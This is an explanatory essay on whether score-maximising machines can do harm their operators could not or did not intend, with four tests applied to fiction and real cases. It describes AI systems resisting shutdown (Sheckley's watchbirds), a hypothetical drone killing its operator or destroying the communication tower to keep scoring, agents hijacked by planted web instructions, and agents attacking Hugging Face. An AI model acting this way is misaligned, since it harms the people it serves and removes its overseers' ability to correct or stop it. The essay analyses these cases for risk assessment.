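# Could a goal-maximising machine do harm that its human operators could not?

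## What is a goal-maximising machine, and what would it mean to exceed its operators?

A goal-maximising machine chooses the actions it expects to raise a score the most. A chess program, for example, looks for the move most likely to win. How well this description fits today's AI systems is disputed, but many now act in the world by browsing websites, running code and sending messages on a person's behalf. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats this ability to act as the important difference between AI agents and earlier generative AI. People can do great harm with far simpler machines or none at all, so the open question is whether a machine that pursues a score can do harm that its operators could not do, or would not have done.

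Sceptics answer that a machine is a tool, so its owner is responsible for any harm it does. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) puts this view most plainly. The group, drawn from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences, met in 2010 at a retreat run by two British research councils. They wrote five rules for the people who design, sell and use robots, and none for the robots themselves, which they called "simply tools of various kinds, albeit very special tools". They held that if a robot breaks the law, one or more human beings always bear the legal and moral responsibility. They allowed that a robot may adapt its behaviour, and that users may make it do things its designers never foresaw, and concluded that designers should think ahead and owners should supervise. The essay *AI as Normal Technology* takes a similar view of present-day AI. It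 groups AI with electricity and the internet, objects to treating it as something like a separate species, and argues that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

This view has considerable merit, but it conflates blame with power. A crane lifts loads that no crew could lift by hand, and its owner is still responsible if it drops one. Knowing who is to blame for a machine's harm tells us little about whether that person wanted the harm or could have caused it without the machine.

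### A robot that hunts robots

Suppose a security firm wants to keep intruding robots out of a warehouse yard. It builds a robot hunter, a wheeled machine with cameras and a cutting arm, and gives it a score that rises by one whenever another robot stops working.

The hunter is an agent, a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. A thermostat barely qualifies, and a program with no body that reads web pages and issues commands also counts. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tracing harmful agents to the people behind them, describes the usual modern form as a language model (a program trained on text to produce more text), a loop that calls the model repeatedly, and tools such as a browser or a telephone line.

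An operator is the person or organisation that builds, deploys or directs the machine, so the firm is the hunter's operator. Chocron and colleagues use the word slightly more narrowly, for whoever deploys the agent and holds the account with the company that hosts its model. That operator sets the agent's objectives, instructions and tools. The hosting company sees only the calls to its model, not what the agent then does elsewhere.

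An objective is the quantity used to score the machine's results, either during training or in its program. The hunter's objective is the number of robots destroyed. This differs from the firm's aim of keeping the yard free of intruders, because destroying one of the firm's own delivery robots also scores a point.

A maximiser is an agent that picks whichever available action it expects to score highest. If P(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome s, and U(s) is the score of that outcome, then

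expected score of a = Σ P(s | a) × U(s), added up over every outcome s,

and the maximiser takes the action for which this sum is largest. Say the hunter can chase one intruder with a 90 per cent chance of catching it, or cut through a charging station with a 30 per cent chance of ruining the twelve delivery robots plugged into it. The chase is worth 0.9 points and the charging station 3.6, so the hunter cuts the charging station. Who owns the twelve robots does not enter into the sum.

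A machine that follows a simple fixed rule can look like a maximiser. A robot with the rule "cut anything that looks like a robot" would also clear the yard of robots, but it would cut up a poster of a robot too. A maximiser with an accurate model of its surroundings would leave the poster alone, because cutting it scores nothing. On an ordinary night, with no poster, an observer could not tell the two machines apart. Calling a machine a maximiser is therefore partly a prediction about what it would do in circumstances that nobody has tried yet.

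The controller is the part of the machine that turns sensor readings into actions. An engineer can write one as a list of rules. In a neural-network controller, a large set of numbers called weights determines the behaviour instead. Camera readings enter the network as numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output to the next layer. The last layer's output drives the wheels and the arm.

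Training sets the weights, which start out random, so the hunter at first moves aimlessly, usually in a simulation. A training program records the score and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actions that came before high scores more likely. After many rounds the network hunts well, although no engineer wrote down how to hunt. Computer scientists call this reinforcement learning. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the hope behind it, which is that if the agent gets reward only when it does what people want, the actions that earn the most reward will be the ones people want. Even successful training guarantees only that the network scored well in training, not that it will pursue the score in new surroundings.

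In an early experiment at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, two agents learned to shoot each other although they had, in effect, only been told to collect apples. TechCentral's *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us* describes a two-dimensional game in which the agents had to gather as many apples as they could, and each could fire a ray that temporarily froze the other. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but quickly learned to shoot when apples ran short. Agents with larger networks shot more often however many apples there were. It is easy to read too much into the experiment, since the researchers had put the ray into the game themselves and freezing an agent in a toy world hurts no one.

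The label "machine-maximising agent" is ambiguous. It can mean a machine that maximises something, or an agent that maximises the number of machines, such as a robot factory scored only on how many robots it produces. The question about operators concerns the first kind, whatever its objective. Making more machines is one of many possible objectives, and the hunter's objective is nearly the opposite.

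### Four ways to go beyond an operator

A harm can be beyond a machine's operators in at least four senses, each with its own test. Evidence that a harm passes one test is often no evidence that it passes the others.

- The ability test: could the operators have done this harm at all without the machine? The hunter catches a robot that dodges too fast for any guard, using any other equipment the firm could get, to hit it.
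- The scale test: could they have done it at the same speed, size and cost? Three guards with hammers can wreck ten robots in a night, and a thousand hunters can wreck ten thousand.
- The cooperation test: would they have needed many human helpers, who might have refused? To smash every rival delivery robot in a city, the firm would have to recruit hundreds of people, some of whom would go to the police, whereas a fleet of hunters needs only a few technicians.
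- The orders test: did any operator intend or order the harm? The hunter rolls out of the yard and destroys a neighbour's robot lawnmower, which nobody at the firm wanted.

The tests can give different results for the same harm. Any guard could have wrecked the lawnmower with a hammer in a minute, alone and at no cost, so the harm fails on ability, scale and cooperation. It passes on orders because nobody wanted it done, which shows that a machine with no more ability than a person can still do harm that no person wanted. The campaign against the rival's robots passes on scale and cooperation but fails on orders, because the firm wanted all of it.

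The result of the ability test depends on who the operators are and what else they own. An army can do many things without the hunter that a lone burglar cannot. A fair comparison therefore needs a baseline, which is the situation without the AI system. Researchers use this baseline to measure the system's uplift (how much more a person can achieve with it) and its marginal risk (how much danger it adds). There is also no sharp line between ability and scale, since three guards cannot, in practice, do a job that would take them a thousand years. Some extreme harms, such as eliminating humanity, may be beyond the ability of any group of people.

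The sceptics' premise that machines are mere tools counts against them on the question of cooperation. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics commentary on safety, robots as products, and responsibility*, accepted for the sake of argument that humans are responsible and robots are not, and pointed out that using robots then replaces responsible agents with non-responsible machines. A guard ordered to smash a neighbour's property can refuse, stall or tell someone, and anyone planning a large crime has to allow for such resistance. The more completely a machine is a mere tool, the less of this resistance remains. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, which restores some of it, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that people can consistently circumvent the safeguards on models with biological and chemical misuse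 capabilities.

The orders test is the easiest to pass. A boiler that bursts does harm nobody ordered, and boilers were bursting long before anyone built a computer. By this test alone, a maximiser would be one more source of industrial accidents. The difference, if there is one, is that a maximiser's harm results from a choice among actions. Unlike a burst boiler, a hunter that gains a point by leaving the yard has the same reason to leave again tomorrow. If the firm mends the gate, the hunter may find another way out, because getting out has become a step towards its score (theorists call such a step an instrumental goal).

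Unordered harm is also much more common than loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A hunter that is halfway through destroying a lawnmower while a guard runs up to switch it off passes the orders test, but this is far from loss of control. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

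### Malicious and well-meaning operators

Chocron and colleagues classify the harm that agents do by what the operator was trying to achieve. A malicious operator uses the agent to cause the harm or contribute to it. What they call a benign operator does not seek the harm, but the agent causes it anyway.

One of their malicious cases is a romance-scam agent that carries on hundreds of conversations at once, each with a victim who sees only the invented suitor. The swindler intends all of the harm, so it doesn't pass the orders test. But no swindler could keep up hundreds of courtships alone, and swindlers usually solve this by hiring accomplices, who may talk. The harm therefore passes the scale and cooperation tests. Another of their operators runs hundreds of false personas on internet forums, each adapted to the habits of its forum, and the same reasoning applies.

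An agent can do harm for several reasons even when its operators mean well. One is the way it pursues its goal. A company might tell an agent to reduce the number of customers who cancel, and the agent might find that guilt-laden messages work and escalate to harassment. Another is operator error, as when a badly configured price-monitoring agent sends another company's service millions of queries an hour and slows it down for everyone else. The price monitor closely resembles the boiler. The harassing agent is more interesting because it did what the company asked and found the harmful method by itself.

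Chocron and colleagues also count hijacked agents among the cases with well-meaning operators. For example, an agent browsing the web reads an instruction that an attacker has planted on a page and starts sending private data to the attacker. The account holder is innocent, but under the orders test this is a deliberate harm, because the attacker was directing the machine at that moment and wanted the result. A harm passes the test only if nobody directing the machine intended it.

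Good intentions do not excuse an operator from responsibility for harm. Chocron and colleagues say that their distinction concerns intent, and that it does not determine the severity of the harm or the operator's ultimate responsibility. California had already written part of the sceptics' position into law in October 2025. The law, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil suit on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025).

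The argument became practical in 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI that November. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta compared AI to a car or a toy, which nobody may build or test without proper safeguards if it can hurt people. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to the words "rogue" and "autonomous" because they think such language helps to build the company's defence by drawing investigators towards the model's behaviour and away from managers' decisions.

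They are right that "the agent went rogue" is a poor excuse, but it can still be a fair description in the limited sense that no operator ordered what happened. To find out whether the managers were careless, an investigator has to start by asking what they intended and what they could have expected. AB 316 leaves room for that inquiry. AGORA's *California AB 316*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, notes that defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The security firm could not use the hunter's autonomy as a defence, but it could still argue that no reasonable person would have expected a yard robot to go after a lawnmower. That argument sounds more plausible the better a machine is at finding methods nobody thought of.

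It can also be hard to find a machine's owner. Boden and colleagues wanted people to be able to find out who is responsible for any robot, and suggested a register like the British one for cars. Software agents have no such register. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its systems while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its own tests, and according to Chocron and colleagues the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected. They propose planting a distinctive phrase or pattern where the agent will read it, then asking the company that hosts the model to search a short stretch of its logs for that phrase or pattern. This identified the right session almost every time when operators weren't trying to hide. It doesn't work if the agent's model runs entirely on the operator's own computers.

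## What happens when machines are built to destroy other machines, in fiction and in fact?

Writers imagined machines like the robot hunter long before anyone could build one. In *Watchbird*, a story in the February 1953 issue of *Galaxy Science Fiction*, the American writer Robert Sheckley described an armed flying machine built only to destroy other flying machines. It appears near the end, as a remedy for an earlier machine that has gone wrong. That machine went wrong gradually, and its makers had a reasonable excuse at each step.

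### Sheckley's watchbirds

In Sheckley's *Watchbird*, researchers discover that most people about to commit murder give off an unusual brain wave and that their glands behave oddly. Engineers build a detector for these signs into a small flying machine, the watchbird, which patrols a city and stuns anyone who shows them. Seven firms win government contracts to make watchbirds, each with its own region of the country.

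The detector alone would stop only an estimated 70 per cent of murders, because some murderers do not show the signs. The engineers add learning circuits to stop the rest. Gelsen, one of the seven manufacturers, objects that a machine should not make decisions that belong to people. The government's representative reminds him that he had testified in favour of the circuits, and the learning version goes into production.

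Gelsen's chief engineer, Macintyre, lists five conditions built into the machine:

1. Its purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
2. Murder is an act of violence in which one living organism breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of another.
3. Certain chemical and electrical changes give most murderers away.
4. Some living organisms commit murder without showing those changes.
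5. Data that fit the definition in condition 2 can reveal them.

Because of conditions 4 and 5, the watchbird looks for new signs of murder, with condition 2 as its only guide to what murder is. Each watchbird also shares whatever it learns with all the others at once, and nobody monitors the exchange.

At first the results are excellent, and violent crime halves, then halves again. One watchbird stuns a panicking thief before he can shoot a grocer. Another kills a hired gunman who shows none of the usual signs and keeps getting up to take aim again.

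Then a watchbird knocks out a slaughterhouse worker, because condition 2 mentions living organisms, not people. Gelsen tells the meat packers to mechanise and thinks the circuits need a little adjustment. Soon the watchbirds are protecting a convict in the electric chair, a horse from its driver's whip, and deer and fish from the people who hunt them. An old man who tries to swat a fly gets a mild shock, and his weak heart stops. A watchbird stops a surgeon from making an incision, and the patient dies.

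Washington orders a temporary shutdown. The watchbirds have no central control, so the firms must switch them off one at a time when they come in for their weekly repair check. One firm switches off about a quarter of its machines. The remaining watchbirds receive data showing that things that flew, sensed and worked have stopped functioning. Under condition 2 this is murder if a watchbird is a living organism, and nobody had told them that it wasn't. A watchbird knocks out the next engineer who reaches for the switch, and the rest stop coming in. They still have an order to return for repairs, but the order to preserve life takes priority. Sheckley's machines resist being switched off because of a loose definition, but theorists have a more general explanation of why a machine with a goal might do so.

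The watchbirds count cars as alive, as they do themselves, so drivers can no longer turn off their engines. They go on to protect radios, crops and finally the Earth itself, which ends ploughing. They also begin to kill routinely. Their designers had allowed them to kill a murderer if all other means failed, and the watchbirds' own data show a steep rise in murders since they began work, because far more acts now count as murder. Starvation does not count, because no single act causes it. Famine sets in, and ordinary homicide rises by half while the watchbirds are busy with spiders and parked cars.

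Without repairs the watchbirds will wear out in six months to a year, which is too long for a country that cannot harvest its food. The manufacturers build the Hawks, which are faster and better armoured and have learning circuits designed for hunting. Because remote control would be too slow and the matter is urgent, the Hawks have neither remote control nor restricting circuits. The Hawks bring down 72 watchbirds one day and 50 the next, because the watchbirds are learning to take cover. Gelsen asks what the Hawks will hunt when the watchbirds are gone, and advises Macintyre to start designing something to hunt the Hawks. In the last lines a Hawk discovers that some living organisms are not made of metal.

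If the government and the seven firms together count as the operators, the famine fails the ability test, because a government with an army can stop farmers from planting without any flying machines. It passes the scale test, because there are only thousands of watchbirds, and no police force of that size could keep a whole country's farmers, fishermen and surgeons from their work. It passes the cooperation test more clearly, because most police officers would refuse to electrocute a man for digging potatoes, whereas Macintyre praises the watchbirds because nobody can bribe or drug them. The famine also passes the orders test, since everyone involved wanted fewer deaths.

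The Hawks' destruction of the watchbirds fails the orders test, because the firms want it, but any killing of people afterwards would pass. Gelsen's warning doesn't change this, because people can foresee a harm without intending it. The warning would, however, weaken any claim in court that nobody could have expected the Hawks to start killing people. Before the first Hawk flies, the head of another firm is arguing that the watchbirds were a government project and the government should pay.

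The watchbird is a poor example of a maximiser, because Sheckley has it respond to each stimulus without comparing totals. His plot also has a logical gap. Once the watchbirds count themselves as living organisms, every killing they carry out is a murder under condition 2. A machine minimising murders would have to include its own, and it could electrocute a rabbit to save a lettuce only if doing so prevented more deaths than it caused. The watchbird is closer to the robot that cuts anything that looks like a robot, except that the range of things it attacks keeps growing. So the story is mainly about what can happen when designers give a machine a loose category, a way of widening it and permission to use force.

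### Colonel Hamilton's drone

Seventy years later, a US Air Force officer told a shorter story about a machine that was closer to a true maximiser, and for about a week many people mistook it for fact. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) reported it in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, an account of a conference that the Royal Aeronautical Society held in London that May. The officer, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, was the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone scored points for finding and destroying surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator made the final decision on each strike and sometimes told the drone to leave a site alone. According to Hamilton, the drone killed the operator. After the trainers taught it that it would lose points for doing so, it destroyed the communication tower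 that carried the operator's orders.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the drone finds ten sites worth one point each and the operator forbids four of the strikes. An obedient drone scores 6, while a drone that kills its operator can strike all ten sites and score 10. If the trainers deduct 20 points for killing the operator, that plan scores −10 and obedience is again the better choice. But destroying the tower also silences the operator and carries no deduction, so it still scores 10.

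The test never took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* records that the Society added a notice to its page on 2 June, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said that the Air Force had never run such an experiment and would not need to run one to see that the outcome was plausible. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, also reported that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way. An Instagram video posted on the day of the correction still claimed that the drone "had a mind of its own".

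Hamilton is half right that nobody needs to run the experiment. Arithmetic is enough to show that the scoring rule rewards getting rid of the operator. But it cannot show that a trained drone would learn this, because that depends on details the story leaves open.

One of them is what the drone may do when it receives no instruction. If it can fire unless someone forbids it, it can score more when the operator is silent. But if it needs approval to fire, it can earn no more points once the operator is dead, so the highest-scoring policy includes keeping the operator alive and the tower working. In Hamilton's account, the operator both approves and forbids strikes, so it is unclear which rule he had in mind.

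The simulation would also have had to make these attacks possible, because a drone that learns by trial and error can discover only what its simulated world allows. The programmers would have had to give the operator a location, let the drone's weapons hit friendly targets, and make the orders stop when the tower fell. DeepMind's apple-gathering agents likewise learned to shoot only because the researchers had given them a ray. A drone that planned ahead with an accurate model of its own base could work out such attacks without having tried them, but Hamilton described one that learned by trial and error to score points.

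### What a story can show

A story can show that a chain of causes is coherent. Sheckley's describes at least one way a machine built to prevent killing could cause a famine, which some readers may not have thought possible. This is useful, but a story can do little more, because its author decides whether each cause has its effect.

The watchbird famine depends on at least six conditions: a definition that is too broad, circuits that widen it, a network that spreads each change to every machine, permission to kill, no way to switch the machines off remotely, and a machine that counts itself among the things it protects. If each condition had an independent 50% chance of holding, the chance of all six holding would be 1 in 64. Nobody knows the real chances, and one bad design decision could create several of the conditions at once. But however convincing the famine is to a reader, the story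 is no evidence of how likely it is.

Sheckley also makes some generous assumptions about his machines. Their senses are nearly perfect. A watchbird can smell a man's glands from the air and notice a fly in danger indoors, and one gets into a locked prison by a route nobody in the story can explain. Sheckley is more careful about maintenance, since the watchbirds come in for weekly repairs and wear out within a year without them. Yet the disaster depends on famine arriving before the machines fail, and Sheckley chose both dates. The watchbirds also have no rivals until the Hawks appear. Nobody seems to consider calling in the air force, whereas a modern army could send interceptor drones after hostile ones. Hamilton's scenario favours its drone in a similar way, by placing the drone's own operator within range and leaving the base unguarded.

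Armed forces deliberately use fiction for the more modest purpose of raising questions about technology. Robinson and Bridgewater report that the same London conference heard from Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Brown, a US Air Force officer on exchange with the Royal Air Force, who was working on a series called *Stories from the Future* to raise such questions with decision-makers. King's College London's *Imagining the RAF in 2040* describes four imagined days in the lives of people doing RAF jobs that year. *Watchbird* and Hamilton's drone also suggest good questions to ask about a real machine. What exactly counts as a target? What happens if the operator says no, or says nothing? Who can turn the machine off, and how long would it take?

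### Programs built to remove other programs

A program called Reaper was one of the earliest real machines that hunted other machines. In 1971 the programmer Bob Thomas wrote Creeper, which moved from computer to computer on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and printed a message daring people to catch it. Ray Tomlinson altered Creeper so that it sometimes copied itself, and wrote Reaper to find the copies and shut them down.

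Tomlinson explained his reasoning in OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*. A program that copies itself might not detect that it had already visited a site, and so keep copying and jumping forever. Reaper similarly needed a way to determine when its job was finished. But only about 28 computers on the network ran the right operating system, so Reaper could keep a list and visit them all. According to Tomlinson, Creeper never caused an unintended problem. The people who ran the other computers had given permission for the system that carried both programs, and the team ran the demonstration only a few times. When the interviewer asked whether a modern Reaper could clear the internet of malicious software, Tomlinson said, after what he called 45 seconds of thought, that he didn't think it was practical.

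In August 2003, somebody released a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself between computers) that tried to remove another worm, without asking permission. The target, Blaster, was getting into machines through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Bekker (2003), in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*, reported that the second worm used the same flaw and thought it looked like "a misguided attempt to do good". Security firms called it Welchia or Nachi. According to a statement from the security company Symantec, published by ITWeb as *Symantec security response upgrades W32.Welchia.Worm to level four threat* (2003), the worm deleted Blaster's file, tried to download and install Microsoft's repair, and restarted the computer.

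The damage came from the way Welchia searched for its next machine. Each copy sent out pings, which are short messages that check whether a computer is present at a given address. Each ping was only 92 bytes long, according to the equipment maker Cisco, but a thousand infected computers in one company, each sending a hundred pings a second, would add 100,000 pings a second to the network's ordinary traffic. Cisco's customers saw the processors in their network equipment overload and traffic get lost.

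Symantec raised Welchia from level two to level four on its five-point scale after reports of severe disruption inside large companies. Doug Pearson (2003) wrote in *Urgent*, a warning to university security staff, that several universities had reported serious trouble and that some were blocking pings altogether. Theresa Rowe (2003), of Oakland University in Michigan, replied that the flood had "effectively stopped all traffic" on her network, where the effects of a power cut made matters worse. Smarter MSP, a trade blog and a weaker source than these, adds that Welchia shut down the US Navy's unclassified computer system on 18 August and carried instructions to delete itself on 1 January 2004, more than four months later. Symantec's manager for Africa complained that Welchia was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster, even though its author seems to have wanted only to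 get that cleanup done.

BrickerBot was built to do damage, though also for what its author saw as the public good. In late 2016 criminals used a program called Mirai to take over large numbers of poorly secured internet-connected devices and flood websites with traffic. F5's *BrickerBot* says that a project named Internet Chemotherapy allegedly began that November, to rid the internet of such devices before criminals could recruit them. BrickerBot's author says in Slashdot's *Developer of BrickerBot Malware Claims He Destroyed Over Two Million Devices* that it had 84 routines that tried to make a device secure. For devices too badly designed to protect, it had a "Plan B", which wiped the device's storage and left it unusable, or "bricked". The watchbirds also went from stunning to killing when milder methods seemed to fail, but they made the change themselves, whereas BrickerBot's author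 had written both plans in advance.

BrickerBot's creator said he had disabled two million devices by April 2017 and more than ten million by the time he retired that December. Both figures are his own, and he had an obvious interest in large ones. Slashdot's *Author of BrickerBot Malware Retires, Says He Bricked 10 Million IoT Devices* reports that he published his source code, which let anyone use it, and a list of outages he said he had caused at internet providers. SC Magazine's *BrickerBot creators announce retirement from active operations* reports that he considered the project a technical success but stopped because he had begun to worry that it made researchers' warnings about dangerous new networks of hijacked devices look like false alarms.

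### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot is a machine built to destroy other machines. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them, and it launches missiles at those the software marks as threats. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, found that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one. But the units also destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, although they had no air-defence role in that war. Their orders were to stop ballistic missiles and to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

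The Tornado was coming in to land in Kuwait late on 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. Programmers had based the criteria for such missiles on the many types available worldwide, not on the few that Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado met those criteria. A friendly aircraft should answer an automatic radio challenge with an identification signal, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, of which the crew had no warning. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a simpler backup signal. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew had limited information about other aircraft in the area.

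The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. They had followed their rules of engagement, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Ministry's summary notes that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. *Lessons Learned*, published on the Australian Army's professional-education site, The Cove, concludes that automatic systems work within the parameters people give them. The same could be said of the watchbirds and condition 2, although Patriot was not widening its own category, which was already too wide when the war began.

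Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. But US Patriot units fired on only eleven targets in the whole campaign, and Hawley (2007) calculated in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that 18 per cent of those engagements hit their own side. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very small chance of misreading each flight makes false alarms a large share of all alarms. Any machine that hunts a rare target among many harmless objects has this problem, including a robot-hunting machine in a yard full of delivery robots.

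Hawley, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied why the crews had not caught the errors. Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the developers did not fully fix this, and the crews were not warned about it in training. Over 25 years, engineers had automated more and more of the system, and its operators had become supervisors without being taught how to supervise it. The general who commissioned the research complained of "absolute trust in automation". Hawley put much of the blame on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

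In Hamilton's story, the drone kills its operator because the operator keeps saying no. The Patriot crew could also have said no, but they had little time to decide and were used to trusting the machine, so they didn't. Human judgment did not guarantee safety either. The Defense Science Board describes a third incident in the same war, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery believed to be an enemy missile site.

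### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital's trading software shows how much harm a simple program can do before anyone stops it, although it wasn't built to attack other machines. Knight was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012, the program made more than four million trades while processing 212 small customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million.

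The US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), trace the fault to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused Power Peg's old switch, but a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. When trading opened, the switch turned on Power Peg on that server, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer worked.

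From about 8 a.m. an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Once trading began, senior staff could see a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control blocked orders once the account passed that limit. The engineers looked for the fault while the program kept trading. They then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. They stopped the orders after 45 minutes, when Knight held unwanted positions worth more than $6 billion. The prices of 37 stocks had moved by more than ten per cent, with Knight accounting for over half the trading in them. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle charges that its safeguards had been inadequate.

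Four million trades in 45 minutes is about 1,500 a second. If a human trader can make one trade every ten seconds, Knight would have needed nearly 15,000 traders to do the same damage in the same time. Some of them would surely have asked why they were still buying shares for a customer whose order they had already filled.

### How the real cases do on the four tests

The fair comparison for these older machines is with people who have the same money and equipment but no program doing the work.

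| Case | Ability | Scale | Cooperation | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welchia's network failures | Fails: a few people with wire cutters can disable a network | Passes: one worm disrupted many organisations within days | Passes: doing it by hand would take a large gang | Passes, if the author meant well |
| BrickerBot's ruined devices | Fails: anyone can smash a router | Passes, if the author's count is even roughly right | Passes: millions of devices would need many vandals | Fails: the author wanted them disabled |
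| Patriot's friendly aircraft | Fails: a fighter pilot can make the same mistake | Fails: two aircraft in about 30 days | Fails: one pilot would be enough | Passes: the crews thought they were firing at missiles |
| Knight Capital's losses | Fails: a rich firm can buy unwanted shares by hand | Passes: it would take about 15,000 traders | Passes: some of the traders would object | Passes: the losses ruined the firm's own trading day |

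No case passes the ability test, not even Sheckley's famine. The scale and cooperation tests mostly give the same result, because a job too large for a few people requires somebody to recruit more. Patriot is the deadliest of the real cases but does worst on the tests, which measure what a machine adds and not how much a harm matters.

People wrote Welchia's search routine, Patriot's criteria and Power Peg line by line. None of these programs had learned a goal, yet all three did harm that nobody ordered. The crew in Kuwait had a minute to prevent it, while Knight's engineers had 45 minutes and made things worse. A machine therefore doesn't need intelligence or desires to do harm before the people in charge of it can stop it.

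Sceptics can fairly reply that these were ordinary engineering failures that ordinary engineering could have prevented. The SEC found that a written rule requiring someone to double-check the installation could have averted Knight's losses. After the Tornado was lost, the commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft confirm its identification signal after take-off, and the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot's operators to have more control. Such repairs last because nothing in the machine works against them. With the right code on the eighth server, Knight's program would have filled its 212 orders and stopped. None of the real machines behaved like the watchbirds, which stayed away from the factory once Gelsen and his colleagues began switching them off.

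## How is the harm that an AI system adds measured?

The estimate that Knight Capital would have needed nearly 15,000 traders to do the same damage by hand is a crude measure of what a machine adds. AI researchers make this kind of comparison more carefully, measuring how much a system helps one person (its uplift) or estimating how much it adds to the risk to the world (its marginal risk). The two can differ widely, since a system that makes a crime far easier adds little risk if nobody wants to commit it.

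Marginal risk is the risk with the AI system minus the risk at the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. The same arithmetic works for harm to robots. Suppose a vandal attacks a yard of 20 delivery robots once every ten years and disables 4 each time, an average of 0.4 a year. If he gets hold of a robot hunter and disables 14 each time, the average rises to 1.4, so the hunter's marginal risk is one robot a year. But if the hunter makes the job so easy that he attacks every two years, still disabling 14 each time, the average is 7 and the marginal risk is 6.6.

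*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to estimate how much risk language models add to real threats. Analysts first estimate each part of a scenario without the models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and specialists' judgement. They then calculate the added risk. This method works better for harms with a long record than for catastrophes that have never happened.

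### The uplift ratio

Ability is easier to measure than risk, because researchers can run an experiment. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a "harmful capability uplift ratio":

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people alone).

They also give a synergy ratio, which compares the partnership with whichever partner does better alone:

S = (performance of people with AI) / (the larger of people alone and AI alone).

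Calculating both ratios takes three sets of trials. In the first, people attempt the task with ordinary tools such as a search engine. In the second, the AI system attempts it alone, and in the third, people attempt it with the system's help. Without ordinary tools, the people in the first set would do unrealistically badly, and the AI system would look more dangerous than it is.

Suppose the vandal alone disables 4 of the 20 robots, the hunter alone disables 12, and together they disable 14. Then U is 14/4, or 3.5, and S is 14/12, or about 1.17. The hunter more than triples the damage the vandal can do alone, while the vandal adds only a sixth to the hunter's. S falls below 1 when the vandal hinders the hunter. If they disabled only 10 robots together, U would still be 2.5, but S would be about 0.83, because the hunter disables 12 without him.

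When the person alone scores zero, U has no finite value, because calculating it would mean dividing the joint score by zero. With a joint score of 14, U is 14 if the person alone disables one robot and 140 if he averages a tenth of a robot, and it grows without limit as his score approaches zero. Vaccaro and colleagues write this case as U = ∞ and treat it as a "novel-capability flag", which calls for the closest scrutiny because the system has enabled a person to do harm that he could not do alone.

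This resembles the ability test, but only for the person in the experiment, since an army might score well above zero unaided. The flag also doesn't measure the size of the increase, because it goes off whether someone goes from zero robots to one or from zero to 20. And a zero in a small experiment can mislead. If 20 volunteers all fail unaided, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

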